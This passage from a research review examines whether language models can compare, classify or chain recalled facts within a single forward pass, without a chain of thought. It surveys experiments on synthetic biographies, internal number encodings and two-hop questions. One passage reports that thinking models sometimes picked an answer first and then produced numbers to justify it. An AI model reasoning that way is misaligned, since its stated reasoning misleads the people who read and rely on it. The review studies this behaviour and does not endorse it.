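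Training on questions in a suitable order can reduce how many are needed. A model that started with two-hop questions and moved on to three-hop and then four-hop ones needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing all the questions from the start helped much less. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly had models practise recall first, but this helped little in most cases. They report no run in which a model first learned to state luckiness scores and then learned to compare them.

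The facts covered by the practice questions matter, as well as the number of questions. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* by removing particular facts from the practice questions of an 8-layer model. If the model had seen a fact only on its own, it could eventually use that fact as the first step of a two-hop question, but never as the second. It could use such facts as the first step when 80% of the facts were available for practice questions, but not when only 50% or 30% were.

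Ye and colleagues also found that a model can represent the intermediate answer without being able to use it. Early in training, when the model could answer hardly any new two-hop questions, the researchers could already read the intermediate answer from its internal state 92.1% of the time. At first, the model represented the same entity quite differently depending on which question had led to it. As these representations grew more alike, the model began to answer new questions. This may be why rewarding Llama for representing the intermediate answer did not teach it to answer two-hop questions directly.

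Their model learned to answer new combinations even when it was trained only on two-hop questions and answers, without the single facts. Seeing the facts separately as well made it learn much sooner.

Ordinary text may rarely contain enough suitable examples. A web page is more likely to give two people's birth dates than to say which is older, and each comparison covers only one of a huge number of pairs. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) added data to 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, to raise the ratio of combined facts to single facts. Grokking appeared once that ratio passed a threshold. This result is encouraging for real facts, but it depended on changing the data.

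### Why the biography models did worse

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models differently from the two studies in which direct comparison worked. The table shows the main differences.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li, main model | Wang and colleagues, comparison | Pengmei and colleagues, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| When practice questions began | After the model had learned the facts | From the start | From the start |
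| Weights trained on the questions | Small LoRA corrections | All | All |
| Names | Usually several tokens | One token | One token |
| Possible values | 12, 28 or 100 | 20 | About 20 |
| Share covered by practice questions | 2.5–50% of people | 90% of facts | 90% of entities |

The timing of the questions may matter most. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this for recall. When each person had only one biography, models that saw recall questions from the start answered more than 85% of them correctly for held-out people, while models that saw the questions only in fine-tuning mostly failed. A model that practises answering questions while it is still learning the facts can store them in a form that suits the questions. Mixing in questions from the start didn't help when models had to name a person from their attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li don't report trying this for classification or comparison, and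 none of the other studies tested timing for comparison.

LoRA alone probably doesn't explain the poor results, since fine-tuning all the weights worked even worse. This doesn't show whether training all the weights from the start would help.

Splitting names into several tokens slows learning but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Wang and colleagues gave entities two-token names in the two-hop task, with up to 40 entities sharing a first or last name. The model took longer to generalise to new combinations of practised facts, but it eventually did so in every case. Token splitting can't explain the difficulty with months either, because each month was a single token in the main biography model.

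A shortage of questions per fact could explain slow learning in classification. There is only one even-month question to ask about each person, so memorising the answer means storing one yes or no, and working it out from the stored month would save little storage. Comparison is different because each person can appear in many pairs. The main model trained on 2.4 million sequences. If each sequence contained at least one new pair, the model saw at least 48 comparisons per person for 50,000 people, several times the ratio at which Wang and colleagues succeeded.

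But a model doesn't have to memorise every pair. It can learn a separate score for each person in the training comparisons and compare those scores, which gives the right answer for every training pair but doesn't help with anyone else. Wang and colleagues' harder task shows that transformers can learn such scores from comparisons alone. In their ordinary comparison task, the training data also stated the values, so a second set of scores would have duplicated facts the model had to keep anyway. The biography model no longer saw the biographies during fine-tuning, so a separate score for each name may have been easier to learn.

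Longer training could have removed these scores, if weight decay works as Wang and colleagues suggest. At each step, the training method used in both studies multiplies every weight by

1 − (learning rate × weight decay)

before adjusting it to fit the data. With Allen-Zhu and Li's settings, a weight that the practice questions did nothing to maintain would shrink by about 24% over the 50,000 steps of fine-tuning. In their largest run, which used a lower learning rate, it would shrink by about 8%. Over the roughly 700,000 steps that Wang and colleagues needed for two-hop questions, it would shrink by more than 99.9%, assuming a constant learning rate. This is only a rough guide, since real weights rarely serve a single purpose, but it suggests that the biography runs ended long before weight decay could do much to favour the stored facts over memorised answers.

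The share of people covered by the training questions may also matter. Ye and colleagues found that it did for two-hop questions, and the biography models were trained on questions about at most half of the people. Allen-Zhu and Li raised the share and the number of people together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

A large number of possible values remains a serious obstacle even when the other conditions are good. The biography models did worst on majors, which have the most values. Pengmei and colleagues' sorting model had practice questions from the start, all its weights free to change, single-token names, questions about 90% of the entities and 200,000 steps of training. With about 100 values, its direct answers were still no better than random orders. To test whether the number of values alone is enough to cause the failure, one could train a model to pick the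 higher of two entities under the same conditions, first with 20 values and then with 100.

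## How do pretrained models compare real people and places?

Between June and September 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on real people with the same kinds of questions they had given their small models. They couldn't control GPT-4's training data, so they looked for people whose birth dates it could recall. They took 33,617 people with complete records from a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, asked GPT-3.5 when each was born, and kept the 4,779 whose birth dates it gave correctly. GPT-4 could state these people's birth dates 99% of the time.

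Allen-Zhu and Li then asked GPT-4 whether each person was born in an even month. They also drew 1,000 random pairs from each of several periods and asked whether one person was born before the other. Every question began with an instruction to answer yes or no concisely, so that GPT-4 would not write the dates first. They report that GPT-4 struggled with both tasks. It compared birth dates correctly 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910.

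With 99% recall, GPT-4 could have compared up to about 99% of the pairs correctly, but it got only 71.1% right. If it guessed whenever it failed to use both dates, it used them for only about 41% of the pairs.

For people born between 1900 and 1910, the baseline is 54.5%, because ties make "No" the more common answer. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error is about three points either way, so an accuracy of 52.3% is no better than guessing.

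Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that GPT-4's accuracy depends on how many relevant examples it saw in training. But two random birth years between 1900 and 1950 are also much further apart, 17 years on average, than two between 1900 and 1910, which average less than four. A model with only a rough idea of when people lived would therefore do much better on the longer period, and these scores don't show whether this or a difference in training data is the cause.

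The researchers also couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen too few such questions about real people and places to learn the task, because they didn't know how many were in its training data. They describe the test as illustrative and base their argument on the results for invented people. In May 2024, they found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on individual examples of this kind.

### Ordering events and presidents

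A later OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, made almost no mistakes when putting only two items in chronological order. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested it, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, on twentieth-century events and US presidents. They first asked the model for each date on its own and dropped any item it got wrong. The model then had to put a shuffled list in chronological order without writing any dates. The table gives GPT-4.1's results for events, with 20 lists of each length. The last column converts the reported rank correlation (Kendall's τ) into the share of pairs in the right order, (1 + τ)/2.

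| Events in list | Lists in perfect order | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 94% |
| 20 | 0% | 94% |
| 50 | 0% | 91% |
| 100 | 0% | 83% |

In Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman's results, pairwise scores stay above 90% up to 50 events. These scores are more relevant to comparison than the quick disappearance of perfect lists, which the paper emphasises. A perfect list is a very strict test, since ten events form 45 pairs and getting two or three of them wrong is enough to spoil the list.

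These pairs were easier than the ones GPT-4 failed on. There was one event for each year of the century, so two random events were about 33 years apart on average, and the description of an event often contains clues to its period.

For presidents, a model can use a different shortcut, which is to recall one of the many lists that give them in order. GPT-4.1 put the full set of 43 in almost perfect order, but it made more mistakes on random selections of 10 to 25. The researchers had left Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump out of the full set because their terms were not consecutive, yet the model added at least one of them in 95% of the trials with that set. It therefore seems to have reproduced a familiar list instead of comparing dates.

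Reciting the list helps less in deciding whether several presidents were all alive at the same time. In batches of six groups, with half the groups having overlapping lifetimes, GPT-4.1 was right 95.0% of the time for pairs of presidents, 91.0% for groups of three and 85.4% for groups of four. It leaned towards "No" with larger groups, and its accuracy fell to 62.4% when all six groups of four had overlapping lifetimes.

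The study also included a classification task close to the even-month question. GPT-4.1 received the 43 presidents in random order and had to pick out those born in an even year, then sort them. It chose exactly the right 22 in fewer than ten of 100 trials. A perfect selection requires 43 correct judgements, so this low score doesn't necessarily mean the model can't judge parity. If errors were independent, a model that judged each president correctly about 90–95% of the time would do no better.

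Other selections failed for more specific reasons. When asked for presidents born in Ohio or Virginia, GPT-4.1 wrongly included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore every time. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman had checked only that the model could recall when each presidency began, so it may simply have had these two presidents' birthplaces wrong.

Reasoning removed nearly all of these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet selected the right presidents for Ohio or Virginia in 2 of 100 trials without its extended thinking mode and in 98 with it. GPT-5 sorted presidents perfectly at every list length with medium or high reasoning effort. With minimal effort, it did about as well as GPT-4.1.

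### When choices contradict the model's own numbers

Checking whether a model has stored a fact is harder for quantities such as river lengths than for dates, because a rough figure is often good enough for a comparison. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each model's choices with the numbers it gives when asked directly. The paper tests ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families.

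The questions covered ten attributes:

- the atomic numbers of elements
- the heights of buildings
- the populations of cities
- the populations of countries
- the elevations of mountains
- the heat of chilli peppers
- people's social media followers
- the lengths of rivers
- the capacities of stadiums
- the student numbers of universities

Most of these sets had about 1,000 entities, chosen for their popularity. The researchers paired each entity with one partner from the lower half of the ranking and one from the upper half, which gave a mixture of easy and close comparisons. They asked about every pair 12 times, using six wordings and both orders of the names. In half of the wordings they asked for the larger entity, and in the other half for the smaller. They told the model to reply with only a name.

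The researchers scored the answers in three ways. Pairwise accuracy is the share of choices that are correct. Numerical accuracy is the share that would be correct if every choice matched the model's own numbers. Internal consistency is the share of choices that agree with those numbers. Suppose a model puts the Danube at 2,000 km and the Rhine at 1,200 km, but names the Rhine as the longer river. Its figure for the Danube is much too low, but the two numbers are still in the right order, so the pair counts towards numerical accuracy. The choice of the Rhine lowers both pairwise accuracy and internal consistency.

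Numerical accuracy sets an upper limit on how well a model could compare two entities using the numbers it recalls, even if those numbers are only roughly right. It was well above pairwise accuracy in every model. The smallest models chose barely better than chance, even though their own numbers would have given them better answers. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy did not always rise with it. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had more accurate numbers than some much larger models but made worse choices.

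Two scoring choices may have inflated the results. When a reply contained several figures, the researchers used the one closest to the truth. They also dropped comparisons for which a model gave no usable answer. Llama3-8B lost 11.4% of its comparisons this way, and 47.6% for one attribute. If it failed mostly on obscure entities, the remaining questions were easier, which would help explain its surprisingly good results. Dropped comparisons can't explain the overall gap, though, because it also appeared in several models that lost less than 1% of theirs.

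### Order, fame and word association

If models don't follow their own numbers, something else must be influencing their choices. Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues: the order of the names in the question, popularity (measured by page views), and word association, meaning whether a name tends to occur in contexts more like those of "longest" or those of "shortest".

In ordinary data, cues such as popularity are hard to separate from knowledge. The more popular of two countries has the larger population in 68% of pairs, so a model that always picked the more popular country would seem to know something about populations. Among chemical elements, the more popular one has the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are more familiar.

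To separate the influences, the researchers labelled each comparison by whether each of the three cues, and the model's own numbers, pointed to the right answer. They then selected equal numbers of comparisons from each of the 16 possible combinations of labels, so that every cue was right half the time and no two cues were correlated. This left fewer than 100 of about 4,700 country comparisons for eight of the ten models, so the results for all attributes together are more reliable than those for single attributes.

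They measured the influence of each cue with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer / accuracy when it points to the wrong one

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. For order, the researchers reported the effect in whichever direction each model leaned, since some models may favour the name listed first and others the name listed second.

Order was the strongest of the three cues in every model. In Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was almost twice as high when the correct name was in the model's preferred position as when it wasn't. For a model with 50% accuracy overall, a ratio of 2 would mean scoring about 67% in the first case and 33% in the second. The ratios for popularity were about 1.1 to 1.25, and those for word association were typically 1.05 to 1.15. For a model with 60% accuracy overall, a ratio of 1.25 would mean scoring about 67% when the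 cue favored the correct name and 53% when it didn't.

The effects of popularity and word association are small enough that an unmeasured factor could explain them. The researchers estimate that such a factor would only need to be associated with both the cue and correct answers by a ratio of between about 1.1 and 1.6. The effect of name order is much less open to this objection, because the experimenter can swap the names without changing anything else.

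The ratio for the model's own numbers grew with model size, reaching about 1.5 in the largest models. In most small and medium-sized models, it was lower than the ratio for order. Even 1.5 is modest, since the ratio would be infinite for a model that always followed its numbers. Such a model would be right whenever its numbers were in the right order and wrong whenever they weren't.

But the balanced sample makes models look less reliant on their numbers than they are in ordinary use. In half of the sample, the model's numbers put the two entities in the wrong order, which is most likely when their true values are close or the model's estimates are uncertain. Models also gave different numbers when the wording changed, so the number recorded for a river may not be the one that influenced the choice. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that such noise pulls the ratio towards 1.

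### Choosing a strategy, or comparing imprecisely

Lehmann and colleagues also used a simple statistical formula to predict each model's choices from the three cues alone. The predictions were right 59–70% of the time on average, depending on the model. The models' own numbers predicted choices better than the formula did for larger models, but worse for the smallest ones.

The researchers conclude that either the numbers or the cues can explain the vast majority of choices. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any choice matches one of the two predictions when they disagree. If they agreed half the time, a model that chose at random would still match at least one of them in 75% of cases.

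When the two predictions disagreed, the smallest models more often chose the answer predicted by the cues, and larger models more often chose the one predicted by their numbers. Choices that followed the numbers were usually correct, while those that followed the cues were often wrong.

Larger models were also more likely to follow their numbers when those numbers were far apart. To measure this, the researchers took the average gap between a model's two numbers when its choice followed them, subtracted the average gap when its choice followed the cues, and divided by the typical spread of gaps within each group. The result was about 0.04 for models with 1 billion parameters and 0.79 for those with 32 billion. Larger models also tended to follow numbers that were accurate and that changed little with the wording of the question.

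Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as evidence that larger models have learned when their knowledge is reliable and use shortcuts when it isn't. But a model that always used the same method could produce the same pattern. It might make an imprecise comparison of two stored values and add a small bias towards famous names and towards one position. When the values are far apart, the bias is too small to matter. When they are close, or the model's knowledge of them is vague, the bias will often decide the answer. A larger model with more precise comparisons would then seem better at choosing when to use shortcuts. The study is based on the models' outputs, so it can't distinguish between these two accounts.

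### What thinking changes

When the three Qwen3 models could use up to 1,024 tokens for a chain of thought, their pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, and their internal consistency rose by nearly as much. In the balanced sample, all three cues then had a negligible influence on the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, but the order of the names still strongly affected Qwen3-1.7B.

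The thinking models agreed with their own numbers less often than one might expect of models that write both numbers down. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the chains of thought and found several reasons. In some, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. In others, it skipped the reasoning, argued from rules of thumb, or ran out of tokens before answering. Sometimes the numbers differed from those the model had given when asked directly.

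The consistency measure can be misleading when a model gives different numbers in its chain of thought than when asked for them directly. For example, Qwen3-32B was asked which mountain was lower, Mount Davis (979 m) or Grand Colombier (1,534 m). When asked earlier for their heights, it gave 2,160 m for Mount Davis and 1,686 m for Grand Colombier, which would make Grand Colombier lower. In its chain of thought, it instead gave about 1,482 m and 1,547 m, and correctly answered Mount Davis. The researchers compared this answer with the earlier heights, so they counted it as inconsistent even though it matched the heights in the chain of thought.

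The remaining inconsistency therefore doesn't show how often a thinking model's answer contradicts the numbers it recalled. Measuring that would require comparing each answer with the numbers in the same chain of thought. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from using the numbers better and how much from recalling more accurate ones.

### How models encode years and quantities

Several studies have found that models encode numbers such as birth years in order. Birth years would be hard to compare if nothing in a model's encoding indicated that 1902 is closer to 1910 than to 1990.

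Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for this order in the internal state of Llama 2 13B and other models. For each of six attributes, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each name, which in Llama 2 13B consists of 5,120 numbers. They then searched for a few directions, or fixed patterns of change to these numbers, that predicted the model's answer. Seven directions explained 91% of the variation in the birth years the model gave. The variation explained was at least 79% for death years, populations, latitudes and longitudes, but reached only 43% for elevations.

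They then changed the internal state along these directions to see whether the answers changed. Llama 2 13B normally gives the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year correctly as 1902. Pushing its internal state one way along a birth-year direction moved the answer through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012, and pushing the other way moved the answer back to 1880. Across 100 other people, the size of the push had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the year the model gave.

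The edits also changed other attributes. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed the death year the model gave for a person almost as reliably, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, edits affected unrelated attributes nearly as much as the intended one (0.53 compared with 0.65 on average). Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may represent many attributes on one shared scale from small to large. If so, other attributes could easily affect a comparison of populations.

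Estimates drawn from a model's internal state can also be more accurate than its written answers. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, asked open models for statistics about places and companies, such as the unemployment rate in a US county. They also trained a simple linear formula to estimate the same statistics from each model's internal state. For uncommon statistics, such as the share of mortgages in arrears, the formula ranked places much more accurately than the written answers did, and a few dozen labelled examples were usually enough to train it. For common statistics, such as population, the written answers were as good or better.

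When a model's choice contradicts the number it states, the choice could rest on a better estimate inside the model. That can't be the usual explanation in the study by Lehmann and colleagues, because the choices there were less accurate than the numbers. Still, models may have enough information to make better choices than their stated numbers suggest.

### Changing a birth year to change the answer

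An ordered encoding helps a model make comparisons only if the model uses it to do so. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested this with questions about who was born first, who died first and which place was further north. They started with 5,000 people and places, removed those for which the model couldn't give the relevant number, and wrote 5,000 comparison questions about the rest.

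Llama 3 8B's accuracy depended heavily on the wording. With the best of ten wordings, it scored 75.6% on births and 74.8% on deaths, but with the worst it scored 50% on both. Its best score on latitude was 56.0%. The model could state all the individual numbers, so its recall would have allowed much higher scores. The best scores for births and deaths are close to the 75% that a model could reach using only one of the two dates.

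The researchers then found a birth-year direction and pushed the internal state along it at the last token of the second name. This changed more yes-or-no answers than pushing in a random direction, both for births and deaths in Llama 3 8B and for births in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models therefore used the encoded year of at least the second person. The test doesn't show whether they also used the first person's year, because the researchers never changed it. A model that used only whether the second person was born early or late would respond the same way.

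The edits worked only in about the first half of the layers. In Mistral 7B, the effect was largest around layer 11 and had disappeared by about layer 16 of 32. By then, attention had presumably copied the year to later tokens, so changing it at the name no longer had an effect. This suggests that these models have many layers left to compare the years, so their errors are probably not mainly caused by a shortage of layers after the lookup.

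Latitude is an exception. A few directions in Llama's internal state accounted for more than 80% of the variation in latitude, but the model's comparisons were close to chance, and the edits changed few more answers than random ones did. A model can therefore encode numbers in order and still fail to use them in comparisons. The biography models may have had the same problem with majors, although nobody has tested how they encoded the luckiness scores.

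### Comparing numbers in the prompt

Two studies from 2026 separated comparison from recall by putting the numbers in the prompt. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained simple formulas to read the size of each number from a model's internal state. These estimates were good enough to rank two numbers that differed by a factor of two or more, but they did no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other.

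A formula trained to read the result of the comparison directly did better, and much better in four of the seven open models. The models therefore seem to compute which number is larger, as well as holding an estimate of each. This formula was less accurate when the numbers were close, as expected if models compare quantities imprecisely. Such imprecision could also explain why larger models seemed to choose their strategies so well.

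*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested how models compare lengths in different units, such as centimetres and metres. When the researchers edited the internal state of models such as Qwen3-4B, they could control the answer more reliably by separately changing the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units than by changing the overall length of each item. The models seem to combine these two differences instead of using the reliable method of converting both lengths to a common scale, even though they are given all the information they need.

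## Can recent models combine recalled facts in a direct answer?

The best models of late 2025 could usually add two recalled numbers without writing either one down. In tests that Greenblatt published in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right total 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. Models were much less reliable when they had to use one recalled fact to look up another. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of these two-hop questions correctly, and the older GPT-4 answered 9.7%.

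### Sums and chains

Adding two recalled numbers takes the same steps as ranking two birth years. To add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death, a model has to recall 92 and 76 and then do one operation on them. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can do both lookups in the same layers. Like subtraction, addition is a stricter test than ranking, because one number alone doesn't reveal the total.

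A two-hop question is more like classification, because in both the second lookup can't start until the first has finished. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall 86 and then find that element 86 is radon. To say whether Anya was born in an even month, it has to recall October and then find that October is even. The resemblance isn't exact, since every element has its own name while six months share the answer "yes", and shared answers were harder for the biography models to learn.

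### Invented and natural facts

A model's ability to combine two facts depends heavily on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models answering directly did no better than chance on questions that combined two invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. This was true even after they were trained on similar questions about other couples. With a chain of thought, they usually answered correctly.

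The same paper then tested pairs in which only one fact was invented. Llama 3 8B learned facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The experimenters then asked questions that also required a fact about the real thing, such as who created her favourite language. Llama was not trained on two-hop questions this time, but about 20% of its direct answers were correct. It could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs for which it could recall both facts.

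The paper describes this result as surprising and does not settle on an explanation. One possible explanation comes from the small models that Ye and colleagues trained, which could use a fact seen only on its own as a first step but never as a second. Here the first step is from Nadia to her favourite language, Scala, and the second is from Scala to its creator, a fact that Llama may have used in many combinations during pretraining.

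Models also combined two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. When facts about ten other couples separated the two facts in the training documents, accuracy fell back to chance.

These results limit what the biography experiments can show about models trained on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu and Li included the biographies in pretraining rather than adding them later, but the biographies only stated each person's birth month and never used it for anything else. Web text mentions months in many contexts, such as calendars, school terms and horoscopes. The biography experiments are good evidence of how much practice a model needs when its training text contains only bare statements of fact, but weaker evidence of what a model can do with facts that appeared in many contexts in its training text. One way to check would be to teach a pretrained model invented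 birth dates and then ask which fall in even months, so that only the dates are new to it.

A model can learn facts in pretraining and still fail to combine them in a direct answer. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, left some invented people out of all pretraining text that combined facts. Models that answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly still failed on questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. The researchers tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the training text. This helped with new questions about the people in those additions, but never with questions about anyone else.

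Karmim and colleagues suggest that a model must see facts combined in pretraining to answer such questions directly. This is too strong if it means seeing them combined for each person, because the main biography model learned to classify the birth months of people it had never seen in a classification question. Llama also answered some questions about fictional people it had been trained on only through single facts. In both cases, though, the second step used familiar information, either about the twelve months everyone shares or about a real language such as Scala. A friend's birth date, by contrast, is a fact about one invented person.

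### A fact the model can say but not use

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) argues that fine-tuning stores a fact in a form that a model can state but can't use in a second lookup. Shi taught models changed facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models could name the new country, but they often gave the old country's head of state or just replied "Japan".

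The model's internal state helps explain why. When a model reads the word "Japan", its middle layers come to represent the country in a form later layers can use. After fine-tuning, the phrase "the country of citizenship of" the person mostly failed to produce a similar state. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, the state was closer to the new answer than to the old one in 38% of questions, up from 23% before training. Replacing it with the state produced when the model reads the new answer's name raised direct accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%.

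Shi then trained models to produce the right state themselves. Besides the usual training on the fact, the method reduces

distance = ‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖²

where *h* is the model's state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and *e* is the original model's state after reading "This is about Japan". Another term keeps descriptions of other people as they were. The training includes no two-hop questions.

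On the half-invented questions from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, this raised Llama 3 8B's direct accuracy from 17% to 49%. The most one could expect was 67%, the model's score when the question named the real thing. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 11% to 41%, with an expected maximum of 66%.

That earlier paper also tried, and failed, to train a middle layer to represent the intermediate answer. Its training target was either the word the model should say or that word's representation before the first layer. Shi retested both targets, and neither got above 22%. The earlier failure therefore seems to have come from choosing the wrong target, and isn't good evidence that training the intermediate step can't work.

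The improved models had the same number of layers as the ones that failed, so a lack of layers can't explain most of the failures on these fine-tuned facts. Something similar may happen with birth months. The biography models learned to output "October" after a person's name, and a written hint gives them "October" as input. But Shi tested only two-hop questions, so we don't know whether the method would help with classification.

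### Keeping shortcuts out

Testing models on real facts avoids the problem of artificial training but brings back the problem of shortcuts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could correctly answer the United States just because she is American. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such questions. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped any question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. They also excluded questions that a model could still answer with the person's name removed.

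They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions, counting only cases where the model knew both single facts. The best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, answered 8.4% and 7.6% of these correctly when answering directly. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o answered 92.8% correctly. Scores were about three times higher on a similar set without the safeguards, so earlier studies had probably overestimated how often models combine facts.

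Scores depended greatly on what linked the two facts. When the link was a country, as in questions about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When the link was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall scores are so low because the link is a year in 6,975 of the questions and a country in only 166.

Yang and colleagues suggest that training text combines facts about countries more often than facts about years. They also found that Mistral 7B represented the linking country internally more often than the linking year. University names may also make the first lookup easier. The researchers removed the most obvious clues, but a name can still reveal the university's language and so narrow down the country. Birth years come with no such clues, and they are the closer match to classifying or comparing dates.

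The study left out comparisons because a model can easily guess the answer when there are only two options. It found a little direct evidence that models can combine facts they have never seen together. For OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, the researchers could check that the subject and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. Of 110 questions where the model knew both facts at some point in training, it answered 13 correctly at some point. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the individual facts before it answered the question correctly.

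### Greenblatt's chains and sums

Greenblatt made shortcuts unlikely by choosing facts that have little to do with each other. One of his questions is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall that the atomic number is 37 and then who won in 1937. Other questions start with someone's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives, and use that number to pick out an element, an Oscar winner or a state by the order in which it joined the union. Longer questions add another step, such as the winner's birthday or the state's flower.

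He also avoided steps that a model could skip. For instance, "the 17th US president" is such a familiar description of Andrew Johnson that it hardly requires a lookup. For the Nobel questions, he used only years with a single winner. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first, so the questions were answerable. Greenblatt reports these checks only for Opus 4.5, so GPT-4 may have failed some questions because it couldn't recall the facts.

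| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are with filler tokens. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. If Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four as it did from two to three, it would have answered about 19% of four-hop questions correctly. The sharper drop could mean that the chain no longer fits in one forward pass, though longer chains also use a different mix of facts.

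Accuracy also depends on which facts the questions use. On a set of two-hop questions that Greenblatt expected to involve better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52%, up from 31%. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower, at 53%, down from 60%. He thinks Gemini 3 Pro may be unusually good at recalling award winners.

Models did better at adding several facts than at chaining the same number of facts, as one would expect if they can look up the facts in parallel. Accuracy still fell as Greenblatt added more facts to the sum. With six facts, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although half of the correct totals were above 288. Its answers tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes skipped a number. Many of the numbers were small, so it could skip one and still come close.

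Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse when they had to look up another fact after adding two recalled numbers. Greenblatt asked for the name of the element whose atomic number was the sum of the two numbers. Opus 4.5 got 7.3% of these questions right, compared with 85.7% when it only had to give a sum. Gemini 3 Pro got 36.0%, compared with 89.0%.

These two kinds of question come from a January 2023 prediction by the AI researcher Leo Gao, who expected future language models to keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao set up two questions on the prediction site Manifold to test this. One was whether, by 2026, a model could add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts.

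The harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead). Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler tokens, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that Gao had been wrong on both counts, but noted that Gao probably hadn't meant to allow worked examples in the prompt, which Gemini's main tests included. A model could have seen these particular questions online, but that wouldn't explain the high scores on hundreds of similar sums.

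Gemini has no setting to turn off reasoning, so hidden reasoning may have inflated its scores. Greenblatt put the chance of a large effect at a bit under 10%. Gemini failed on four-hop questions, where reasoning should also have helped, which makes hidden reasoning less likely. Greenblatt also limited replies to 20 tokens, and raising the limit made little difference.

The improvement since GPT-4 is part of a wider trend. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models without a chain of thought on 43 benchmarks, including maths, coding and factual knowledge. They estimated how long humans take on tasks that a model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, though this rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days) and many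 of the human times came from another language model.

### More tokens, same layers

Greenblatt also tested whether extra text before the answer helps, using either filler tokens or several copies of the question.

Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop ones. Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop ones. Some of Gemini's gain may be an artefact, because filler can change how often it starts to reason in its reply, and Greenblatt counted replies with reasoning as wrong. This problem doesn't affect Opus 4's gain.

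Older models didn't benefit from filler. *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without it, and leaves open whether larger models would differ. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude 3 Opus was the first model to improve measurably. Ten copies of an arithmetic problem raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.2% to 60.4%, but made no real difference to GPT-4.1's. The small biography model didn't benefit from its four dots either.

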